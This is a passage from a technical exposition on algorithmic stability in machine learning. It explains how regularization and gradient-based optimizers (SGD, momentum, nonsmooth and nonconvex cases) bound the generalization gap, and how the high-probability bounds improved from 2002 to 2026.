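The first term comes from the penalty and the second from instability. Raising λ increases the first and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 1/√m. Then β is at most 1/√m and the average excess risk is at most 2/√m. Some papers, including those of Feldman and Vondrak, write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², so the same learner has λ = 2/√m in their notation.

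The next table shows the trade-off for 10,000 examples. The last column is the 2002 theorem's bound on the gap for M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| λ | Bound on β | Bound on average excess risk | 2002 bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 24.6 |

At the best λ, 0.01, the average excess risk is at most 0.02, but the theorem's bound is too large to be useful. With a million examples, the best λ is 0.001 and the bound on the average excess risk falls to 0.002, but the theorem's bound hardly changes.

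A larger λ can preserve the theorem's guarantee. With λ = m^(−1/4), β is at most m^(−3/4) and the theorem's bound vanishes at the rate m^(−1/4). Wibisono and colleagues chose this λ when they proved that the elastic net's excess risk tends to zero in probability. The penalty can also raise the excess risk by as much as m^(−1/4), so the guarantee on the excess risk shrinks at that rate instead of 1/√m.

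These rates do not depend on the scale of the problem. If the loss has steepness ρ in the weights and the ball has radius r, the best λ is ρ/(r√m), which makes the bound on β equal to ρr/√m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the same rate with slightly larger constants. They add that the norm of w* is usually unknown, so people tune λ on a validation set. The stability proof assumes λ is fixed in advance, so it does not cover this tuning, where changing one example could change the chosen λ.

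### Could a better analysis avoid the 1/√m rate?

A learner of this kind with the best guaranteed rate cannot have a β that falls faster than 1/√m. Minimizing an upper bound, which gave λ = 1/√m, does not prove this, but the late-bus example does. When λ is well above 1/√m, some value of p makes the excess risk about λ/8. To keep the excess risk below K/√m for every p, λ can be at most about 8K/√m. Since β = 1/(λm) in this example, β is then at least about 1/(8K√m).

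At λ = 1/√m the prediction becomes c = 1/2 + √m · (s − 1/2). This is the learner from the previous section whose gap vanished on fair-coin data while the theorem's bound did not. It is ordinary regularization with the standard choice of λ, although it looked contrived there.

The main alternative to stability is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for all models in the class at once. Feldman and Vondrák note that for several standard convex problems, the best bound it can give is worse by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of weights. With a million weights, that factor is about a thousand.

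The average guarantee does give some control over individual samples. Excess risk is never negative for a model inside the ball, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2/(δ√m) with probability at least 1 − δ. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book improves the dependence on δ by changing the procedure. The new procedure splits the sample into k + 1 equal parts, trains a model on each of the first k, and uses the last part to pick the best. Each model's excess risk exceeds twice the average bound with probability at most 1/2, so all k do so with probability at most 2^(−k), which is below one in a million for k = 20. But each model is then trained on only 1/21 of the data, which makes the average bound about 4.6 times larger, and the final choice adds error. The improved guarantee does not apply to the usual procedure of training one model on the whole sample.

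### The problem left open in 2002

Bousquet and Elisseeff saw the difficulty. In their closing discussion they inserted β = O(1/(λm)) into their theorem and obtained

R ≤ R_emp + O(1/(λ√m)).

They concluded that the result is informative only if λ stays well above 1/√m. They wrote that whether it does probably depends on the noise in the data, and that they knew of no theoretical result guaranteeing that λ won't decrease too fast as m grows.

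The refinement they hoped for, and left as an open problem, was a bound of the form

R ≤ R_emp + O(1/√(λm))

With m = 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, 1/(λ√m) is 1 and 1/√(λm) is 0.1. If λ = 1/√m, the first stays at 1 for every sample size, while the second falls as m^(−1/4). The conjectured bound would vanish for any λ well above 1/m.

Since β is of order 1/(λm), the conjectured bound is of order √β. Their squared-gap bound already gives this order when M does not depend on λ, as with the ramp loss, but not with high probability. Feldman and Vondrak proved the high-probability version in 2018 for every uniformly stable algorithm.

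## How stable are gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent?

The regularized learners above minimize their objective exactly. In practice, people usually start from some initial weights, take a limited number of small downhill steps and stop. Gradient descent steps against the average gradient of all m training losses, where the gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example per step:

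w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t · ∇ℓ(w_t, z_t).

Here η_t is the step size and z_t is the example used at step t. SGD either draws z_t at random from the whole sample at each step, or shuffles the sample and goes through it in the shuffled order. In both cases m steps count as one pass.

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) bounded β for SGD using only the number and size of the steps and a few properties of the loss. Because SGD is random, they defined β by averaging the loss at each point over the algorithm's random choices, then comparing the averages for two samples that differ in one example.

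### Two runs with the same random choices

Suppose two runs of SGD, one on each sample, start from the same weights and draw the same positions in the same order. The distance d_t between their weights after t steps stays at zero until they draw the position where the samples differ.

If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz in the weights, the losses of the two final models differ by at most ρ·d_T at every point, so multiplying a bound on the average of d_T by ρ gives a bound on β.

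When the runs draw a shared example, they apply the same update to two different points, which can stretch or shrink the distance between them. When they draw the differing example, which happens with probability 1/m at each step, their gradients may point in opposite directions. Each gradient has length at most ρ, so on a convex, smooth loss with small enough steps, the distance grows by at most 2η_tρ.

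### When a shared step pulls the runs apart

For a single weight w with loss (H/2)w², the gradient is Hw, so a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηH and the distance between two runs by |1 − ηH|. The distance shrinks if η is below 2/H and stays the same at η = 2/H. With larger steps, both runs overshoot the minimum so far that they end up further apart. On the upside-down loss −(H/2)w², the factor is 1 + ηH, so every step increases the distance.

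These two cases are typical. A loss is H-smooth if its gradient changes by at most H times the distance the weights move. A step on such a loss stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + ηH. If the loss is also convex, write g and g′ for the gradients at w and w′. The squared distance after the step is

‖w − w′‖² − 2η(g − g′)·(w − w′) + η²‖g − g′‖².

For a smooth convex loss, (g − g′)·(w − w′) is at least ‖g − g′‖²/H. The squared distance after the step is therefore at most ‖w − w′‖² − η(2/H − η)‖g − g′‖², so the step does not increase the distance when η ≤ 2/H.

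A loss is μ-strongly convex if subtracting (μ/2)‖w‖² from it leaves a convex function. When η ≤ 1/H, each shared step on such a loss multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ.

### Smooth convex losses

If every loss is convex, H-smooth and ρ-Lipschitz, and no step exceeds 2/H, shared steps add nothing to the distance. The differing example adds 2η_tρ with probability 1/m, so the average distance grows by at most 2η_tρ/m per step. Summing over the steps and multiplying by ρ gives

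β ≤ (2ρ²/m) · (η₁ + … + η_T).

For one pass with η = 1/√m, the step sizes add up to √m, so β ≤ 2ρ²/√m. With ρ = 1, this bound is 0.02 for 10,000 examples and 0.002 for a million. The 2002 theorem's bound on the gap does not vanish at this rate. Steps of size 1/m would lower the bound on β to 2/m, but the model would barely move from its starting point. This is the same conflict between stability and fit as with λ.

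The late-bus example shows where the rate comes from. For a prediction c between 0 and 1, the loss |c − y| has slope −1 if the bus was late and +1 if it was on time, so each step moves c by η towards the recorded answer. If c starts at 1/2 and never reaches 0 or 1, one pass with η = 1/(2√m) ends at 1/2 + √m · (s − 1/2), where s is again the fraction of late buses. Regularization with λ = 1/√m produced the same learner. Changing one answer moves the final prediction by 2η = 1/√m, the most the general bound allows.

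*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved more generally that the dependence on the step sizes and on m is tight. The proof uses a quadratic loss that becomes linear far from its minimum, so that it stays Lipschitz.

Full-batch gradient descent obeys the same bound. The differing example is used in every step, but only with weight 1/m, so it adds at most 2ηρ/m to the distance per step. The bound holds on every run because the algorithm has no randomness. Hardt and colleagues estimated that gradient descent needs about m^1.5 gradient evaluations to guarantee an average excess risk of order 1/√m on smooth convex losses, while SGD needs about m.

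### Strongly convex losses

With strong convexity the runs partly forget the differing example. For a constant step size η ≤ 1/H,

average d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ) · average d_t + 2ηρ/m.

The distance stops growing at 2ρ/(μm), where the contraction cancels the new disturbance, so β ≤ 2ρ²/(μm) however long training lasts. The proof requires every example's loss to be μ-strongly convex and H-smooth. Each step must also project the weights back onto a bounded convex set, because a strongly convex loss cannot have bounded gradients everywhere. Step sizes that decay as 1/(μt) also give a bound of order 1/m.

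The penalty λ‖w‖² makes a convex loss strongly convex with μ = 2λ. It shrinks the weights in both runs by the same factor, so only the steepness of the unpenalized loss enters the bound, which becomes ρ²/(λm). This equals the bound derived earlier for the exact minimizer.

The order 1/m is tight here too, because Zhang and colleagues constructed a strongly convex loss for which β is at least 1/(16μm). They also noted that on ordinary convex problems, generalization does not usually get worse with every extra step, even though the smooth convex bound suggests it would. For linear models whose inputs are well spread over all directions, they showed that a penalty weight of order 1/m⁴ is enough for stability of order 1/m at any training length. But this result averages over samples instead of covering the worst one, and it requires a step size no larger than the order of the penalty weight,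 so SGD needs an impractical number of steps to make meaningful progress.

### Smooth nonconvex losses

On a nonconvex loss, each shared step can multiply the distance by 1 + ηH. With a constant step size, T steps can multiply it by about exp(ηHT). Hardt and colleagues therefore considered step sizes of at most c/t at step t. Since 1/t₀ + … + 1/T is about ln(T/t₀), the shared steps from t₀ to T then multiply the distance by at most about (T/t₀)^q, where q = cH.

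Their proof also uses the period before the runs reach the differing example. They reach it within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/m, and in that case the proof allows the loss to change by its full range. Otherwise the runs separate only after t₀, when the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

β ≤ t₀/m + (2ρ²/(H(m − 1))) · (T/t₀)^q.

The best t₀ is of order T^(q/(q+1)), which makes β of order T^(q/(q+1))/m. This holds when every loss is ρ-Lipschitz, H-smooth and between 0 and 1, and the step sizes never increase and stay below c/t. After one pass, the rate is m^(−1/(q+1)), which is 1/√m for q = 1 and m^(−1/4) for q = 3. The bound vanishes as long as T grows more slowly than m^(1+1/q).

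A simple case contradicts the smaller upper bound, of order T^q/m^(1+q), that Zhang and colleagues state for SGD that shuffles the sample. Their bound would make β of order 1/m after any fixed number of passes. In this case, the model has one weight, which starts at w = 0, and every example shared by the two samples has the loss −w²/2 near zero. A step on a shared example leaves the weight unchanged if it is at zero, but pushes it further away once it has moved. The differing example adds a slope of +1 in one sample and −1 in the other.

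If the runs first draw the differing example at step t₀, they move to about −c/t₀ and c/t₀. By step T the distance between them grows to order T^c/t₀^(1+c), unless the runs have already reached the region where the loss levels off to stay bounded. For any t₀ up to about T^(c/(c+1)), the final distance is at least some constant. The runs draw the differing example that early with probability about T^(c/(c+1))/m, so β is at least of this order. Here H = 1 and q = c, so the rate of Hardt and colleagues is tight in the worst case.

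Larger steps remove the guarantee. In the same example, one pass with η = 1/√m gives a β that does not shrink with m. Half the time, the runs draw the differing example in the first half of the pass, and the remaining m/2 steps multiply the distance between them by about exp(√m/2), enough for the runs to end in different places. For unbounded nonconvex losses, Zhang and colleagues proved that β can grow exponentially with T at a constant step size. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch gradient descent on nonconvex losses, because the differing example affects it from the first step.

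Very long training can also let one example determine where the weights end up. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) considers a single weight that starts at random between 0 and 4. One kind of example has a loss with minima at 1 and 3, and the other kind has a minimum only at 1. If all examples are of the first kind, a run that starts above 2 settles at 3. If one of them is replaced with an example of the second kind, enough repeated draws of it will eventually push the weight past the peak at 2. The weight then stays near 1, where both losses have a minimum. After sufficiently many steps, β is at least a constant that does not depend on the sample size.

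### Convex losses with kinks

The absolute loss and the hinge loss are convex but not smooth, because their slopes jump. Suppose two runs on the loss |w| are at 0.001 and −0.001, and both take a step on the same example with step size η = 0.1. They move to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that such steps accumulate slowly. Convexity still ensures that (g − g′)·(w − w′) is never negative on a shared example. The squared distance therefore grows by at most η²‖g − g′‖², which is at most 4η²ρ². After T shared steps, the distance is at most 2ηρ√T. Draws of the differing example add at most 4ηρT/m on average, so

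β ≤ 2ρ²η√T + 4ρ²ηT/m.

This holds for convex ρ-Lipschitz losses and a constant step size, with the weights projected back onto a bounded convex set after each step. It applies to both the last model and the average of the models produced during training.

The table compares three choices of T and η for m = 10,000 and ρ = 1, with the weights restricted to the unit ball and initialized at its centre. The last column gives an upper bound on how far the averaged model's training loss is above the minimum.

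| T | η | β, smooth losses | β, nonsmooth losses | Excess training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1/√m = 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 |
| m | 1/m = 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| m² | m^(−3/2) = 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the nonsmooth formula gives 2.04, but two points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative. The formula's first term and this limit of 2 both stay constant as m grows. With T = m² and η = m^(−3/2), the terms η√T and ηT/m both equal 1/√m, and β is at most 6/√m. This requires m passes over the data, or 100 million steps for 10,000 examples.

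No other step sizes give this kind of guarantee with fewer steps, up to a constant factor. For the optimization bound to guarantee a training loss within order 1/√m of its minimum, the step sizes must add up to at least order √m. For β to be of order 1/√m, the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of order 1/√m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T step sizes is at most √T times that root, so T must be at least of order m².

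When T is at least m, a better proof cannot improve these stability bounds by more than a constant factor, because Bassily and colleagues proved matching lower bounds. In their construction, the examples common to both datasets have the loss max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν), where ν is tiny. One run stays at zero, where this loss is flat. In the other run, the differing example pushes all the weights just above ν. Each step on the common loss then reduces a different weight by η, so the steps are perpendicular and T of them cover a distance of about η√T.

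The construction requires at least min(T, 1/η²) weights, which is m weights for one pass at η = 1/√m. It also requires a particular starting point. Bassily and colleagues noted that a random start would avoid the troublesome region, and they left lower bounds for randomly started SGD as an open problem.

One-pass SGD can learn well on these losses despite its lack of stability. A classical argument of Nemirovski and Yudin shows that one pass with η of order 1/√m has an average excess risk of order 1/√m. The argument relies on each example being a fresh draw from the distribution, so it fails as soon as SGD reuses an example, and stability helps in that case.

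### Neural networks and the optimizers used in practice

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and several of the other assumptions usually fail as well:

- **Smoothness.** The common ReLU activation, max(0, x), has a kink. Even away from kinks, the curvature adapts to the step size. As *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) recounts, the largest curvature of the training loss tends to hover just above 2/η during gradient descent. That is just past the limit at which a step on a smooth convex loss stops keeping two runs together.
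- **Bounded gradients.** Multiplying the weights of several layers multiplies the network's gradient too, so no single ρ holds for all weights. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, limits each step but does not make the loss itself Lipschitz.
- **Steps of order 1/t.** Practitioners rarely use them because training becomes too slow. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset with both schedules. Steps of order 1/√t converged faster and reached better accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

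Experiments suggest that the worst-case bounds are pessimistic for such networks. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on samples that differed in one randomly chosen example. The distance between the weights grew less than linearly with training time, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. On CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the distance grew much faster if the differing example came early, as the nonconvex proof suggests. These experiments replaced typical examples instead of the worst ones, so they do not measure β.

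Ma and colleagues proved a bound on the average gap for steps of order 1/√t in certain homogeneous networks. In a network of degree three, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by eight but doesn't change the predicted class, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. A step of size η turns this vector as much as a step of size η‖w‖ would on the unit sphere. If the weights shrink as 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t act like steps of order 1/t, and the earlier argument applies.

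The result assumes noisy labels, a loss that pushes the weights towards zero, and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest attainable risk. The last condition excludes networks that fit their noisy labels. Earlier ways to avoid the 1/t schedule include adding noise to the steps and assuming a condition close to convexity.

Many optimizers also use momentum, which adds a fraction a of the previous step to the current one. Hardt and colleagues had suspected that momentum speeds up training but worsens generalization. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* that for smooth convex losses, a fixed a worsens their stability bound by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − a)^(3/2). At the common setting a = 0.9, this factor is about 32. Their proof does not need bounded gradients, because a smooth nonnegative loss has a small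 gradient wherever the loss is small.

Their stability measure averages the distance between models over random samples, so the result does not bound β. For the worst case, Lei and colleagues cite Attia and Koren, who found that the β of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even on convex losses.

There are fewer results to report on Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales the step for each weight using its recent gradients. *Singularity-aware Optimization via Randomized Geometric Probing* (2026) compares coupled runs of Adam with runs of a variant that shortens some of its steps. The comparison is between upper bounds, so it cannot establish that either optimizer is more stable. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a result by Tuci and colleagues that uses the stability of the whole training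 trajectory in place of quantities nobody can compute for SGD or Adam on deep networks. The result assumes that stability rather than deriving it. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) derives uniform-stability bounds for stochastic Gauss–Newton, a method that uses curvature as well as gradients, on deep networks of finite width.

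### Stability on average over the algorithm's randomness

The swapping argument still works when β averages over the algorithm's random choices, but it bounds only the gap averaged over both the samples and these choices, so a single run can still have a large gap. Suppose the earlier learner that stores every departure time now tosses a coin of its own. On heads, it returns the stored answers and predicts "late" at all other times. On tails, it reverses all these predictions. For any sample and any test ride, the loss averaged over the coin is 1/2, so β = 0. Yet on the fair-coin buses, every run still has a gap of size 1/2.

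Coupled runs rule out this kind of cancellation because they bound the average *size* of the change when both runs share their random choices. That average can still be small when a few rare changes are large. In the one-weight nonconvex example, the differing data point has little effect under most orders of the data but decides the outcome under a few. Every order puts some data point first, and replacing that point changes the final loss by a constant amount. So no single order is uniformly stable, although the average over orders is.

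Bounding the mean square of the change controls rare large changes better than bounding the average. If the change is 1 on one run in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.0001 but its root mean square is 0.01. *Algorithmic Stability I* shows that if the root mean square change over the random choices is small for every pair of samples and every test point, then with high probability over the sample, the root mean square gap over those choices is small too. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of runs on such a sample have a gap more than ten times the root mean square gap. A bound on the average change alone does not imply this in general.

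For smooth convex losses, the stability of a single SGD run is easy to bound. With a constant step size, each draw of the differing example adds at most 2ηρ to the distance. If SGD shuffles the data and makes K full passes, it draws every example exactly K times, so β ≤ 2ρ²ηK for every order. If it draws at random with replacement, some examples come up more often than others, but in 10,000 draws from 10,000 examples, the chance that any example comes up nine times or more is only about 1%. On the other 99% of runs, β is at most eight times the bound for the average. Feldman and Vondrák used this concentration to extend generalization bounds to individual runs of SGD, which loosens the bounds by at most a logarithmic factor.

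## Does the gap still vanish when stability falls at 1/√m or more slowly?

Yes, the gap still vanishes in probability whenever β tends to zero, however slowly. The 2002 bound on the average squared gap already implied this, but it allowed a typical gap of order √β, which is far larger than β. In 2018 Feldman and Vondrak reduced the bound on the typical gap to order β + M/√m. They also proved the first bound that holds for all uniformly stable algorithms, vanishes whenever β does, and grows only with log(1/δ).

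### One term for each training example

Multiplying the gap by m gives a sum over the training examples, in which the i-th term is the model's risk minus its loss at zᵢ. These terms are hard to analyze because zᵢ helped to train the model. Bousquet and colleagues therefore replace zᵢ with a fresh example z′, retrain on the new sample Sᵢ, and average over z′:

gᵢ = E[R(A_Sᵢ) − ℓ(A_Sᵢ, zᵢ)], averaging over z′ only.

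The replacement moves the risk by at most β and the loss at zᵢ by at most β, so each term changes by at most 2β. Therefore

|m · gap − (g₁ + … + g_m)| ≤ 2βm.

Accepting this error makes each gᵢ average to zero over zᵢ when the other examples stay fixed. This is because A_Sᵢ is trained without zᵢ, so zᵢ is a new example for that model, and the model's average loss on new examples is its risk.

### Two terms have covariance at most 4β²

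If gᵢ depended only on zᵢ, the terms would be independent and their average would shrink like 1/√m. But gᵢ also depends on the other examples, because the model is trained on them. Stability limits this dependence, because replacing another example zⱼ changes the risk and the loss in gᵢ by at most β each, and therefore changes gᵢ by at most 2β.

Write gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for the value of gᵢ after a fresh example replaces zⱼ. Then

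E[gᵢgⱼ] = E[(gᵢ − gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)(gⱼ − gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)].

This follows from multiplying out the right-hand side, which gives E[gᵢgⱼ] plus terms from three other products. The product gᵢ · gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ has mean zero because gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ does not involve zᵢ and gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ. The other two have mean zero for the same reason, so only E[gᵢgⱼ] remains. Each bracket is at most 2β in absolute value, so the covariance of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4β².

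The average square of the sum g₁ + … + g_m consists of m squares, each at most M², and m(m − 1) covariances, each at most 4β². Dividing by m², taking the square root and adding back the error of 2β gives

√E[gap²] ≤ 2β + √(4β² + M²/m) ≤ 4β + M/√m.

The sampling term can be halved. With the other examples fixed, gᵢ is, up to sign, the deviation of a quantity between 0 and M from its average, so its mean square is at most M²/4. The bound becomes 4β + M/(2√m). At β = 0, this equals the standard deviation of the gap for a fixed model whose loss is 0 or M with equal probability.

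By Chebyshev's inequality, the size of the gap is at most (4β + M/√m)/√δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For fixed δ, this bound tends to zero whenever β does. If β is of order 1/√m, the gap shrinks at the rate 1/√m, as it would for a model fixed in advance. If β = m^(−1/4), it shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4). The gap still vanishes if β = 1/ln m, but with a million examples and M = 1, the root-mean-square gap could still be as large as 0.29.

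The argument also works when some examples have more influence than others. If replacing zᵢ changes any loss by at most βᵢ, the covariance of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4βᵢβⱼ, and the average of the βᵢ can replace β. For example, suppose SGD makes one pass in a fixed order over convex losses with ρ = 1, using step size 1/√t at step t, and the losses are smooth enough to allow the first step of size 1. The earlier bound on β stays at 2 for every m because of the first example's large step. But the average of the βᵢ is at most 4/√m, so the gap still vanishes. *Algorithmic Stability I* also allows unequal influence, and its high-probability bounds use the root mean square of the βᵢ.

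### The 2018 bound on the mean square

For M = 1, Feldman and Vondrak proved that

E[gap²] ≤ 16β² + 2/m.

In their proof, they also evaluate each example's loss on a model trained without that example. They then bound the covariances by comparing each loss with a function that depends on neither of the two examples involved.

With m = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the bound on the mean square is 0.0016 + 0.0002 = 0.0018, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.042. For δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by 0.042/√0.05, or about 0.19. The squared-gap bound from 2002 gives 0.78 for the same values. With a million examples and β = 0.001, the new bound is 0.019, so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of ten.

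Some algorithms have an average gap size of at least order β + 1/√m, so no general bound on the mean square of the gap can be of smaller order than (β + 1/√m)².

### Where the 2002 proof loses a factor of √m

The late-bus learner from earlier, with c = 1/2 + √m · (s − 1/2) for a fraction s of late buses, shows how weakly the terms are related on fair-coin data. Let σᵢ be 1 if bus i was late and −1 if it was on time. If we ignore the cut-off at 0 and 1, which does not change the orders of magnitude, then

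gᵢ = σᵢ · (sum of the other σⱼ)/(2√m).

Each gᵢ has a standard deviation of about 1/2, however long the record is, but the correlation between any two is only 1/(m − 1). For 10,000 buses, the sum of the gᵢ has a standard deviation of about 71, which contributes 0.007 to the gap. If all the terms rose and fell together, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 5,000 and contribute 0.5.

The 2002 proof allows for the larger figure because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest change that one replacement can cause. Changing bus j from on time to late moves each other gᵢ by 0.01, so their sum could move by almost 100. But the terms for late buses go up and the terms for on-time buses go down. On a typical record the two groups are nearly the same size, so the net movement is about 1.

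The same loss occurs in general. Subtracting the part of gᵢ that depends only on zᵢ leaves a remainder that depends on the m − 1 other examples and has a standard deviation of up to order β√m. If the m remainders were perfectly correlated, their average would be of order β√m, which is the middle term in the 2002 bound. Because their covariances are of order β², the average is only of order β. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument would give the same bound even if all m remainders were copies of a single random variable.

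### A bound that grows only with log(1/δ)

Chebyshev's inequality still makes the bound grow as 1/√δ. Feldman and Vondrak therefore proved a second result for M = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 8 · √((2β + 1/m) · ln(8/δ)).

The proof bounds the average of the largest gap among k hypothetical runs of the learner, each on an independent sample. Let T be this average, counting the largest gap as zero if all are negative. By Markov's inequality, the largest gap exceeds 2T with probability at most 1/2. If a single gap exceeds 2T with probability p, then the probability that none of the k gaps exceeds 2T is (1 − p)^k. This must be at least 1/2, so p is at most ln(2)/k. Choosing k = ln(2)/δ makes p at most δ. For δ = 0.05, about 14 runs are enough.

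It remains to bound T. The swapping argument would bound the average gap of any run chosen without looking at the data. It fails for the run with the largest gap, because swapping one example can change which run that is. Feldman and Vondrak avoid this by choosing a run at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · gap/(2Δ)), where Δ = 2β + 1/m.

Runs with larger gaps are more likely to be chosen. Replacing one example changes one run's gap by at most Δ, so it changes the probability of choosing any given run by a factor of at most e^ε. This is the defining property of ε-differential privacy, which limits what a computation's output can reveal about one person's data. The selection rule is the exponential mechanism, a well-known tool from that field, and Nissim and Stemmer had already used it to show that differentially private algorithms generalize.

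The swapping argument now works again. Swapping an example changes the loss by at most β and the selection probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the chosen run has an average gap of at most β + e^ε − 1. Its gap also falls short of the largest by at most 2Δ · ln(k + 1)/ε on average, if we add a dummy run whose gap is always zero. Together,

T ≤ β + (e^ε − 1) + 2Δ · ln(k + 1)/ε.

Raising ε makes the selection more likely to find the largest gap but less stable. The best compromise is an ε of order √(Δ · ln k), which makes T of order √((β + 1/m) · log(1/δ)). The extra runs and the random selection exist only in the proof, so the learner trains once.

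### A shorter proof from the 2002 theorem

In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák noted that applying the older bound to smaller samples gives the same order. If we split the m examples into blocks of m′ and fix all the examples outside one block, the trained model depends only on the m′ examples in that block. The algorithm still has uniform stability β, so the 2002 proof bounds the difference between the model's risk and its average loss on the block, with m′ in place of m.

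The full gap is the average of these block gaps. The blocks are not independent, but they do not need to be. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality bounds the average of an exponential of each block gap. Since the exponential function is convex, the same bound holds for the average of the block gaps. For any m′ that divides m, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ β + (2m′β + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m′)).

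Longer blocks have less sampling error but a larger stability term. The two balance at m′ = M/(2β), where the bound becomes

gap ≤ β + 2 · √(Mβ · ln(1/δ)).

With m = 10,000 examples and stability β = 0.01, the best block size is 50 examples. The 2002 theorem uses all 10,000 at once, which makes its stability term far too large. A few more lines in the original proof would have removed the threshold at 1/√m.

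The table compares the bounds for M = 1 and β = 1/√m. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, larger values carry no information.

| m | δ | 2002 theorem | Mean square and Chebyshev | 2018 high-probability bound | 2002 proof on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.47 | 0.19 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 0.019 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 6.44 | 134 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 6.44 | 13.4 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

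At a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the mean-square bound is the best of the four. At δ = 10⁻⁹ it is useless, and only the bounds in the last two columns shrink to a useful size. The 2018 high-probability bound has large constants, so at δ = 0.05 it falls below 1 only once there are several hundred thousand examples.

### The open problem of 2002

The 2018 high-probability bound settles the problem that Bousquet and Elisseeff left open for regularized learners, whose β is of order 1/(λm). If λ is at most 1, then 1/m is no larger than 1/(λm), and

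√(β + 1/m) is of order 1/√(λm).

This is the bound they asked for, with a factor of √log(1/δ).

The substitution assumes that M does not depend on λ. For support vector regression, M can grow as 1/√λ. Rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1, applying the bound, and scaling back gives a bound of order √(Mβ + M²/m), which in this case is of order 1/(λ^(3/4)√m). This is weaker than the conjectured bound but better than the 2002 theorem's.

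### Excess risk of order m^(−1/3)

The high-probability bound on the gap is still larger than β, which affects the choice of λ. For convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, the penalty can raise the excess risk by λ, and the gap can now add about 1/√(λm). The two are equal at λ = m^(−1/3), so the excess risk is at most of order m^(−1/3) with high probability. This is better than the m^(−1/4) from the 2002 theorem but worse than the average excess risk, which is of order m^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.001 takes a billion examples at the rate m^(−1/3) and a million at m^(−1/2).

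Gradient descent on smooth convex losses has the same problem. After T steps of size 1/√T, the training loss is within about 1/√T of its minimum, and β is of order √T/m. The high-probability bound on the gap is then of order T^(1/4)/√m, which gives the best guarantee after about m^(2/3) steps. The bound on the average gap gives its best guarantee after about m steps. With a million examples, using the high-probability bound therefore means stopping after about 10,000 steps instead of a million, although nothing in the algorithm is a reason to stop so early.

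The mean-square bound recovers the rate 1/√m but depends less favorably on δ. Hoeffding's inequality covers the sampling error, so Chebyshev's inequality is needed only for the part of the gap that comes from the model's dependence on the data. This part is of order β/√δ, so the excess risk is at most of order λ + 1/(λm√δ), plus the sampling error. The best λ is 1/(δ^(1/4)√m), which gives an excess risk of the same order, as Feldman and Vondrák found. The factor δ^(−1/4) is about 2 at δ = 0.05 but 178 at one in a billion. Combining the rate 1/√m with logarithmic dependence on δ requires a high-probability bound that is linear in β, which Feldman and Vondrák proved a year later, up to logarithmic factors.

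## What is the best possible high-probability bound?

Up to a constant factor, the best bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for every uniformly stable learner is

β · log(1/δ) + M · √(log(1/δ)/m),

or M, if that is smaller. The term with M is the sampling error, which has had this form since 2002. Later work improved the stability term, the one with β, which reached its final form in August 2026.

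| Bound | Stability term, up to constants | Size at β = 1/√m, with M and δ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | β · √(m · log(1/δ)) | constant |
| 2018 | √(Mβ · log(1/δ)) | m^(−1/4) |
| 2019 | β · log(m) · log(m/δ) | log(m)²/√m |
| 2020 | β · log(m) · log(1/δ) | log(m)/√m |
| August 2026 | β · log(1/δ) | 1/√m |

At a fixed δ, the sampling error is of order 1/√m. The bound in the last row therefore gives a learner with β of order 1/√m a gap of the same order as that of a model fixed in advance. The 2002 theorem required β of order 1/m for this.

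### Shrinking the sample and the range of the losses

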